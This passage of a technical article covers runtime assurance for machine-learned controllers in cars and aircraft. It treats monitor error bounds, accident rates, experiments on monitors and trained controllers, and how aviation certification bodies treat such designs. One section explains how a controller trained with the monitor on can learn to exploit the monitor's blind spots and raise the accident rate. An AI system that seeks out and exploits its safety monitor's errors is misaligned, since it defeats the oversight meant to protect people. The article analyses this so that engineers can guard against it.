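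- *η* is the probability that the proof about the backup and the plant doesn't hold in operation, for example because a gust exceeds the assumed limit.

A monitor that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If Γ and *η* are both 0.00001 and every *ε*_t is one in a hundred million, the bound for that hour is 0.00038, of which the *ε* terms contribute 0.00036. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that computes the set by a fixed, proven rule with no random choices, which makes every *ε*_t zero. For a classical Simplex design that knows the state exactly, the bound reduces to *η*.

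The limits on these probabilities must hold for every controller. Engineers might calibrate a distance sensor's error on thousands of drives with the current controller, but a new controller may take the car to places where the sensor works less well. Wan and colleagues point out that a calibration based on one controller's drives doesn't by itself satisfy the theorem.

The controller must also have no way to move the plant that bypasses the monitor, and the monitor must not rely on the controller's reports for anything that affects safety. If the monitor skips a check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence is never checked. Letting the controller narrow the admitted set does no harm, because a smaller set contains no new commands.

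### A controller that tries again

Many monitors test each proposal separately instead of computing a safe set, for example by simulating a few random futures or using a second neural network to score it. Suppose such a test admits a bad command 5% of the time. That rate applies to a single proposal, but many learned controllers generate several and submit them one after another until one passes.

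If the first ten proposals are all bad and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With 50 proposals it is 0.92. A controller that tries again after each rejection can cause this even if it isn't malicious.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If a single measurement error would make the test wrong about every proposal, the probability that it errs at least once stays at 5% however many proposals the controller makes. If no two errors can happen together, that probability rises to 50% after ten proposals and 100% after twenty. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

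The fix is to limit the probability that the admitted set contains any bad command. If the controller must choose from a fixed list of 50 commands, the monitor could test each at an error rate of 0.1%. The chance that any bad command passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

This method doesn't work for a car, because its acceleration can take infinitely many values. The monitor can instead use a single bound on the state, such as "the wall is at least 45 m away", to compute the highest acceleration it will admit. If the bound is true, every admitted command is safe. If it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of admitting an unsafe command is at most 5% whether the controller proposes one command or 50, because the monitor compares them all with the same limit. Safety filters already work this way when given the true state and a correct model, since their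 condition defines a set of admissible commands.

### Accidents per hour

The theorem gives an upper limit for the worst controller imaginable. Engineers also want to estimate how often accidents will happen with the controller they have, and for this they use a different calculation:

accident rate = demand rate × probability that the protection fails on a demand.

A demand is an occasion on which the primary controller would take the system out of the safe set unless the monitor intervened. If there is one demand per 100 hours and the protection fails on one demand in 10,000, there is one accident per million hours. Aviation's limit for failures that could cause the loss of an aircraft is one per billion hours, which is a thousand times lower.

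*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains where that limit comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of these 100 failures should happen in the life of the fleet, each may happen at most about once in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure from a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all systems together.

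If the controller makes one demand per 100 hours, the protection can fail at most once in ten million demands to meet this limit. If the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, the controller can make only one demand per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation. Demands can be far more frequent. The drone simulation by Desai and colleagues had about 1.4 per hour, if the crashes were separate from the successful takeovers.

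Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses such a calculation to set a requirement for a neural network. The network looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn a distracted pilot. The safety assessment allows the system to miss 4 signs per 10,000 flights, which is 2 in every 10,000 signs because a flight encounters two on average. The system examines twelve images of each sign and reports the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If errors in different images are independent, the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the limit at 10%.

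This relies on errors being independent across images, which gives the network more chances to find the sign. With the repeated proposals, independent errors gave a bad command more chances to pass. If fog affected all twelve images in the same way, a network that misses 10% of images could miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. The example also differs from runtime assurance because an airport's layout determines how many signs an aircraft passes, whereas the learned controller determines how often a car needs its monitor.

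Engineers must also measure the monitor's failure probability on demands, the scenes in which the controller fails, rather than on all scenes. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail in one scene in a thousand, but only in fog, which makes up 1% of scenes. Each then fails in one foggy scene in ten. If their failures within fog are independent, both fail in one foggy scene in a hundred, or one scene in 10,000 overall. The monitor therefore fails on a tenth of the demands, although it handles 99.9% of all scenes correctly. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which programs developed separately for the same task did not fail independently.

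### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by estimating how likely the simpler of two components is to have any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, rather than how often it fails. They call this simpler component "possibly perfect".

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. It was required to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of faults.

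Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect system, namely that it fails whenever the other does. The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the complex one does on a particular demand. Once the two probabilities are known, they can therefore be multiplied, and the probability that both systems fail on a demand is at most

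*p*_A × *p*_B.

An assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and the same misunderstanding may have affected both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for common causes to the product of the two. With *C* = 0.00001, *p*_A = 0.001 and *p*_B = 0.01, the total is about 0.00002. Better components could at most halve this, because the total can't fall below *C*. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 0.0001, it would still be about 0.00001.

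Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* handles the assessor's doubts another way, by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*_A is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that *p*_B is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to "quasi-perfect" components, whose faults, if any, almost never cause a failure.

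For a monitor that watches a working controller, the bound becomes a rate:

accident rate ≤ *M* + *F* × *p*_B.

*F* is the rate at which the controller would cause dangerous failures on its own, and *M* covers whatever the controller shares with the monitor, such as sensors. If *F* is one per 100 hours, *p*_B is one in a thousand and *M* is negligible, the accident rate is at most one per 100,000 hours.

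This number is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about the monitor. There is a 99.9% probability that the monitor never misses a demand. Otherwise, it may miss every one, and there could be an accident every 100 hours. All the cars in a fleet run the same monitor, so they would all have the same fault.

Rushby explains that evidence of perfection, meaning the absence of faults, can justify confidence over much longer periods than testing can. The aircraft of one type fly about a billion hours in total, but companies can test for only about 100,000. If a system has run for 100,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 100,000 without failure and a negligible chance of lasting a billion. But if careful analysis makes an assessor 90% sure that the software has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least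 90%, however long it runs. Such an analysis requires explicit requirements and a design that people can inspect. A neural network has neither, so Rushby looks for perfection in the monitor instead.

However, a perfect monitor guarantees only that the rules it was given are enforced. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the rules themselves and the sensor readings behind them should be measured by reliability rather than perfection, because they describe the real danger better on some occasions than on others. That reliability again depends on which demands the controller places on the monitor.

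### Interventions that nobody needed

Littlewood and Rushby also count the harm a monitor does when it intervenes without reason. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40° per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while.

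Designers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

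The total risk per hour is therefore a sum:

(harm of an accident × rate of missed failures) + (harm of an unneeded intervention × rate of such interventions).

A good controller reduces the first term but not the second, because the monitor can intervene wrongly at any time. If it does so once in 1,000 hours and one in a thousand of those interventions causes a crash, the result is one crash per million hours, the same rate as from missed demands in the earlier example. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the monitor needs either a very low probability of this kind of fault, such as one in a million, or a response that does little harm. Testing the monitor for false alarms can relax the probability requirement.

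### A safer controller in a less safe car

If the monitor misses some hazards, improving the controller can make the whole car less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a neural network at five stages of its training and had each version drive 2,400 trips. A monitor without machine learning used lidar to detect obstacles and could apply the emergency brake. They recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

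The table compares the second and fifth versions in the default traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

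In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who measured the monitor with the second version and assumed it would work equally well with the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over the four traffic conditions.

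The cars in this experiment were far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common. They present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, so anyone arguing that a system is safe can't assume the effect is absent. The experiment also left out crashes caused by the monitor. A controller that learns bold but safe manoeuvres might trigger more emergency braking, which could cause rear-end collisions.

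Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, while Wan and colleagues conclude that a new controller needs no new safety argument. Both can be right because they consider different monitors and different quantities. The theorem needs no demand rate because it already allows for a controller that makes a demand whenever doing so could cause harm. But it requires a limit on the monitor's errors that holds for every controller. The lidar monitor had no such limit, and it missed between 24% and 46% of the crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic.

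The worst-case bound is rarely low enough by itself. To meet the aviation limit, Γ, the *ε* terms and *η* would have to add up to less than one in a billion for an hour of operation, which no amount of testing could show. Engineers will therefore want their estimate to take into account how seldom the controller makes demands. If they do, the estimate depends on that controller, and they need new evidence whenever they change it. Littlewood and Rushby's *p*_B stays valid for a new controller because it describes only the monitor, but engineers have to estimate *F* again.

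### How training can find the monitor's errors

The fifth version in the driving experiment had trained without the monitor, so it couldn't have learned where the monitor was weak, but a controller that trains with the monitor on might learn this. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out commands, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose the reward is for speed, and the monitor overestimates the distance to the wall on one stretch of road. The monitor then allows higher speeds there, so the controller earns more reward, and training leads it to drive that stretch faster or choose it more often.

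Crashes in training would discourage the controller from driving at the highest speed the monitor allows, but only if the simulator produces them. If the simulator uses the same wrong braking figure as the monitor, the simulated car always stops in time, so the controller learns to drive at that speed. At that speed, the error causes a crash in a real car. A controller that drives more slowly might use the same faulty monitor for years without an accident.

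Suppose the monitor fails on one demand in 10,000 with an ordinary controller. If training makes the situations the monitor misjudges a hundred times as common among the demands, it fails on one in a hundred. With one demand per 100 hours, the accident rate rises from one per million hours to one per 10,000 hours. An estimate from test drives with an earlier version of the controller doesn't cover this case, but the theorem by Wan and colleagues does, because it allows for a controller that deliberately looks for errors.

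### Controllers that come to rely on the monitor

Training with a monitor can also leave a controller unable to work safely without it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens. They trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten controllers for each combination of runtime assurance type, training algorithm and what the controller learned from an intervention, then tested each controller 100 times with runtime assurance and 100 times without it.

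They found that controllers sometimes become dependent. The table gives average success rates for one training algorithm and a monitor that simulates the backup. "Penalty" means the controller lost reward whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Training | Success with runtime assurance | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Penalty | 100% | 100% |
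| Docking in 2D | No penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Penalty | 89% | 92% |

The controllers for docking in two dimensions became dependent on runtime assurance, and the penalty reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. Not all ten controllers in a group became dependent, and the random numbers used in training determined which ones did.

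A controller can succeed about as often without runtime assurance as with it and still depend on it for safety. With a monitor that uses a formula for the safe set, controllers trained without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with runtime assurance and 83% of the time without it. But without it, they broke a safety limit in about two thirds of all time steps. Controllers trained with the penalty docked 89% of the time without runtime assurance and broke a limit in only about one step per run.

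One training method replaced the controller's rejected command with the monitor's correction in the training data, as if the controller had chosen it. This worked badly with the algorithm in the table. The resulting controllers kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with runtime assurance, which intervened about 28 times per run, but without runtime assurance the pendulum left the permitted range after 65 steps on average.

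The most reliable method overall was to train without runtime assurance and penalise violations. This is possible in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend runtime assurance with a penalty for each intervention. They did not settle how large the penalty should be, and their three tasks are much simpler than driving in traffic.

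Later work supports the same advice. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a controller trained with only a safety filter did well with the filter on but much worse with it off. A controller whose reward also reflected safety still reached its goal with the filter off. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that learned controllers performed worse when both the runtime assurance and its penalty were disabled, and concludes that the protection shapes what they learn.

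Some researchers want the controller to adapt to its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, so that the controller learns to avoid moves the filter would override. This should reduce interventions, but engineers who later change the filter may have to retrain the controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can learn without information about the filter and still, in the long run, perform as well as if its training had accounted for the safety rules. That result applies to the controller and filter together, so it doesn't guarantee that the controller would behave safely without the filter.

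As long as the safety theorem's premises hold, a controller that depends on runtime assurance is no more dangerous than any other. Its dependence becomes a risk when the protection is imperfect or switched off. In the docking task with the formula-based monitor, runtime assurance intervened in 242 steps per run for controllers trained without a penalty, and in about one step for those trained with one. Consecutive steps may belong to a single demand, so the demand rates probably differ by less than the step counts. But a controller that relies on its monitor for most of a run gives any flaw in the monitor many more chances to cause an accident.

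## What certification accepts and what further evidence it requires

A company that retrains its learned controller every week would like to avoid recertifying its machine each time. The theorem by Wan and colleagues shows when retraining leaves the safety bound intact. But an authority certifies a whole aircraft against written criteria, which may still require evidence about the learned controller.

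Three claims about what runtime assurance contributes to certification are easy to confuse:

- It reduces the evidence that engineers need about the learned controller.
- It makes evidence about the learned controller unnecessary.
- It certifies the whole system.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that runtime assurance reduces the evidence needed for certification. They call it a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers, because engineers no longer have to design the primary controller to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it. But they add that runtime assurance is not "a substitute for having some level of confidence" in that controller's safety. This caution makes sense, because people's safety may depend on the controller's own behaviour if a premise of the safety theorem fails.

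*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) comes closest to claiming that such evidence is unnecessary. Cofer, who works at the aerospace company Collins, writes that a learned component "may still contain surprises" as long as the architecture keeps them from affecting the system's safety.

Neither Cofer nor Hobbs and colleagues claim that runtime assurance certifies a whole system. For example, an aircraft's certificate also covers its engines and structure, and a monitor that checks flight commands provides no evidence about them.

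### A filter and the military airworthiness handbook

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out what a safety filter changes in a certification. They took an abstract design in which a neural network controls a vehicle through a filter, and compared it with MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria. The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly against the vehicle, as they can with a simple linear formula. The argument for safety then has the form

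*C* ∧ *V* ∴ *P*.

*C* stands for the properties that engineers verify for the controller, *V* for those of the vehicle, and *P* for the conclusion that the vehicle is safe and airworthy. The symbols ∧ and ∴ mean "and" and "therefore". With a filter, the argument becomes

*C*′ ∧ *R* ∧ *V*′ ∴ *P*.

*R* stands for the properties of the filter, and *C*′ and *V*′ are new sets of properties for the controller and the vehicle, which may be easier to verify. For the car, *C* might include "the controller brakes in time for every wall", while *C*′ might include only "the controller's commands reach the brakes and throttle only through the filter". *C*′ is smaller than *C* but not empty, so the study supports the claim that runtime assurance reduces the evidence needed, but not that it makes evidence unnecessary.

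The premises of a safety argument give good reason to believe its conclusion but don't prove it mathematically, so a reviewer has to judge whether that reason is strong enough. Rowanhill and colleagues warn that reviewers who see only detailed test results would have to accept them without knowing why they show that the vehicle is safe. To explain the reasoning, the researchers set it out as an assurance case, a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

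Their main claim is that the network and the filter together are safe even when the network's command is unsafe. This claim applies only if the vehicle carries out the filter's commands correctly and the network and filter stay in uninterrupted control. If a safety pilot takes over, it no longer applies.

Tests in representative scenarios and edge cases support this claim but can't establish it alone. Most of the support comes from the theory of the filter. All the network's commands pass through the filter, which only lets out those that satisfy the safety constraints. To show that the filter does this, engineers need a margin function for every constraint and an analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the constraints at once. Two rules that are correct separately would fail this analysis if they can conflict, like those for the car between a wall and a lorry.

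Rowanhill and colleagues examined the criteria in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook that relate to autonomous control. They kept the handbook's own verification method wherever it was feasible, and only two criteria needed the new argument.

Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events. A complete evaluation is impractical for a complex network. The filter helps only with hazards that its constraints cover, so Rowanhill and colleagues write that the argument would "partially satisfy" the criterion. In the wingman flight test, which uses the same design, the filter fully covered one of six hazards, so most of the evaluation would remain to be done.

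Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all functions of the computer system against their requirements. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for this criterion, apparently because it concerns what engineers have specified, and the main requirement for the control function is to keep the vehicle within the specified constraints. A correct filter does that even if the constraints miss some hazards. The same filter can therefore fully meet this criterion and only partly meet the other.

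The table shows the evidence they require for the margin functions, with examples for the car.

| What engineers must show | Evidence | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints are correct | Written specification, peer review, sign-off by the authority | "Never hit the wall" is the right rule |
| The vehicle model is good enough | Analysis and review, more detailed simulations, checks that these are valid | The brakes deliver 8 m/s² |
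| The model allows for disturbances | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, expert review | The steepest slope and strongest wind |
| The vehicle follows its commands closely | Analysis of tracking models, simulations, checks that these are valid | The car slows as much as the filter commands |
| Engineers know the control rates and delays | Documentation | The brakes respond within 0.1 seconds |
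| The mathematics is correct | Derivation, peer and expert review | The formula *v*² ≤ 2*ad* |
| The filter works in unusual conditions | Analysis, plots of the vehicle's motion, expert review | A gust just as the car reaches the boundary |

None of this evidence concerns the network's performance or training data, which reduces the work of certification. But much of that work shifts to justifying the premises of the safety theorem, above all the plant model. Whether the constraints are correct is a judgement that calculation can't settle, so the table includes the authority's signature.

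Rowanhill and colleagues say the full argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. The largest group is proofs and other mathematical analysis, with 11 items, and the list also includes a hazard analysis. They class everything in the design as safety-critical except the monitoring of the data recorder, so the network is still safety-critical even with the filter.

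The study shows how an argument could work, but no authority has certified an aircraft based on it. Rowanhill and colleagues expect regulators and other experts to examine each such argument. They did not have time to analyse several important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. They also cite earlier work that found that a design that switches to a backup instead of filtering could meet the handbook's criteria for a simple adaptive controller.

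### Functions that nobody asked for

According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification is based on engineers completely specifying and verifying a component's correct behaviour before anyone operates it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires them to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. An unintended function can be dangerous even if the program passes every test of its intended functions.

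For conventional software, engineers look for unintended functions by measuring coverage. They write tests for each requirement and record which parts of the code the tests run. Suppose a braking program contains a forgotten line that releases the brakes above 200 km/h. No requirement mentions this, so probably no test triggers it, and the coverage record shows that the line never ran. The engineers must then explain the line, write the missing requirement or remove the line. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that for the most critical software, the tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome.

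This doesn't work for a neural network. The network might also release the brakes for some strange combination of inputs, but no separate line of code would be responsible, because the same numbers produce both the right answers and the wrong one. Researchers have tried measuring whether the tests activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers full activation easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Cofer adds that engineers can't trace anything in a learned component's code to a requirement.

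Often there is no precise requirement. Goodloe gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of birds. The engineers may have many gigabytes of pictures, but nobody can write down exactly what makes something a hummingbird. Without such a specification, the engineers can't tell which behaviour is unintended.

Cofer proposes applying the requirement to the system instead of the component. The learned component may have unintended functions, but a monitor detects when they are about to make the system unsafe and switches to a safe behaviour.

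### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Collins and its university partners demonstrated this on Deep Taxi, Boeing's platform for autonomous taxiing. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the aircraft steered by this estimate. The aircraft had to stay on the runway or taxiway and was also meant to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

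Three monitors estimated the same distance without using the network:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system preferred this estimate.
- The vision monitor looked for the centreline with conventional edge detection. The system used it if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system used it if the other two were unavailable.

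A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data, which helped determine when the aircraft could resume after an intervention. One program selected the monitor with the highest confidence, and another commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs were correct.

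The "slow" command avoids some unnecessary stops. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so an aircraft whose predicted stopping point was off the runway may now have room to stop. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

The team simulated dangerous behaviour by using badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the monitors failed, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

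Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft can stop and GPS can measure its position independently of the network. Goodloe explains that a monitor can check whether an aircraft is inside a geofence, but not whether a network has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because that would require a precise rule for what a Persian cat looks like. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They may not be able to for a network that recognises pedestrians.

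For the next stage, a system that keeps aircraft apart, Cofer's plan included testing the learned component and verifying its properties as well as using monitors, then combining the test and verification results with evidence from operation. In practice, Cofer's position is therefore closer to that of Hobbs and colleagues than the remark about surprises suggests.

### What the certifying bodies accept in late 2026

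Aviation engineers assign each function an assurance level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D for those whose failure would have minor effects. A higher level requires more evidence.

The design of the aircraft can lower the level a component needs. Under ARP4754A, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, if two independent components would both have to fail before a catastrophe, one can be at level A and the other as low as level C. If certifying bodies applied this to a learned controller with an independent monitor, runtime assurance would formally reduce the evidence they require about the controller.

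In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system, in which rules and validated physical models check what learned models propose. They write that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern", but acknowledge that their sources include a proposed rule, concept papers and an unfinished standard, and "are not one certification regime". In their own texts, the aviation bodies are also more cautious about what a monitor achieves.

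In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), wrote that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It said assurance effort should match the risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". A good monitor arguably reduces this reliance, but EASA doesn't state that a monitor lowers the level of a learned component on board.

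It makes a similar concession only for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A monitor for a learned controller verifies less, because it checks only whether each command is safe, not whether it is right for the task.

EASA still expects evidence on a learned component's requirements, verification, robustness and performance, and on how its developers collected, selected and labelled the data. This evidence must also connect to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

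Much of EASA's framework is still guidance or a proposal. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, and includes a chapter on mitigating safety risks. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue that also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and it took comments until 12 August. EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments for three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

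The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that don't learn while in use. They have left reinforcement learning for a second issue, so the first won't cover many of the controllers that researchers protect with runtime assurance.

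Engineers must still carry out a hazard assessment, and they can't use the draft if the assessment puts the learned part above level C. The presentation doesn't mention monitors as a way to lower that level. However, the draft leaves the existing system-level standards in place, so an independent monitor at level A might bring a learned part down to level C, where the draft applies. The learned part would still have to meet the level C objectives, including those on requirements and data quality. The committee also regards a deployed model as either correct and qualified or neither, which suggests that a monitor wouldn't make up for a model's failure to meet its own requirements.

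The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose paper mentions events from September 2026, still describe the standard as in development.

ASTM F3269 comes closest to making new evidence unnecessary after a change. Its 2017 edition covers uncrewed aircraft with complex functions, and Cofer counts learned components among these. According to Cofer, the goal was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept monitors built to this standard as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep developing the complex function after the initial certification without recertifying the aircraft. This would go further than lowering an assurance level, because later versions of the learned component would need no new certification. But Cofer describes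 a goal, not a decision by the FAA. The manufacturer would also still need the initial certification and evidence that the monitors and the architecture meet the standard.

In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy. The report cites points from the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, including that engineers should use existing standards where possible and that they can't always trace parts of a neural network to requirements. The cited points don't include a lower assurance level for a learned component with a monitor.

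The report tests an alternative to the existing software standards that the FAA and the US space agency NASA are considering. Engineers would have to show that a product has three "overarching properties":

- Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the people who need the product actually want.
- Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

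Innocuity replaces the rule against unintended functions. It allows engineers to use a monitor, because they can show that other components catch the effects of these functions.

Paul and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three units, each with a neural network and a filter for abnormal inputs. The flight management system compares the units' results and must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues added this comparison because a unit can't detect its own network's mistakes on ordinary-looking images.

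They still put the system that contains the networks at level A. Their hazard assessment found that wrong steering data could be catastrophic, but so could the loss of all steering data. The comparison therefore doesn't lower the level, because a monitor that detects and discards wrong data replaces one potentially catastrophic failure with another. The monitor could help to lower the networks' level only if the aircraft had another safe way to steer or stop. The taxiing aircraft had this fallback because it could stop.

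The comparison could also miss errors that the three units share. Paul and colleagues used an existing network trained on simulated images, and its mean squared error was 15.7 at night but at most 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. If all three units used this network, they might agree on a wrong position at night. Even when the units disagree, a system running at ten cycles a second takes one second to announce the failure, and an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s covers 50 m in that time. Paul and colleagues call the three units a simple example and say other methods are possible.

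Engineers would still need a great deal of evidence about the networks themselves. For intent and correctness, they would have to show that the training data suit the foreseeable conditions, and test each network on data that its developers have not used. They would also have to verify the comparison in the flight management system separately. Paul and colleagues list two open problems, which are reliably detecting a network's failures during operation and quantifying its failure probability.

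### Why a monitor may need evidence of its own

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) indicates that evidence about the learned component is necessary. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events, and that engineers must redesign these components to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for.

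According to the report, runtime monitoring is likely to become more important, but some monitors have the same weakness as the components they watch. Suppose a car is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. GPS can show whether it is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require a learned vision component. If that component misses the fog, the car may keep driving itself in conditions that its safety argument doesn't cover.

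Monitors that look for unfamiliar objects can also fail because a network learns to represent only the differences that help with its training task. If every lorry in the training images stood upright, the network may not represent a lorry's orientation, and a lorry lying on its side could look familiar. Engineers can estimate how often the monitor fails by testing it on unusual objects kept out of the training data. But this estimate is valid only if those objects are representative of the ones the car will meet, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment.

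This objection applies to a monitor that has to interpret a scene, but not to one that compares a reliably measured distance and speed with a proven safe set. Many of the most useful learned components work on scenes that the monitor would have to interpret.

Even a monitor without learned parts may depend on evidence about the component it watches. Zheng and colleagues propose a framework that uses runtime assurance alongside testing and formal verification. In it, engineers use test results to identify failure modes and set the monitor's thresholds. If they retrain the component, its failures may change, and the old thresholds may no longer be right. Zheng and colleagues list certifying a system over its whole life and combining different kinds of evidence among the open problems.
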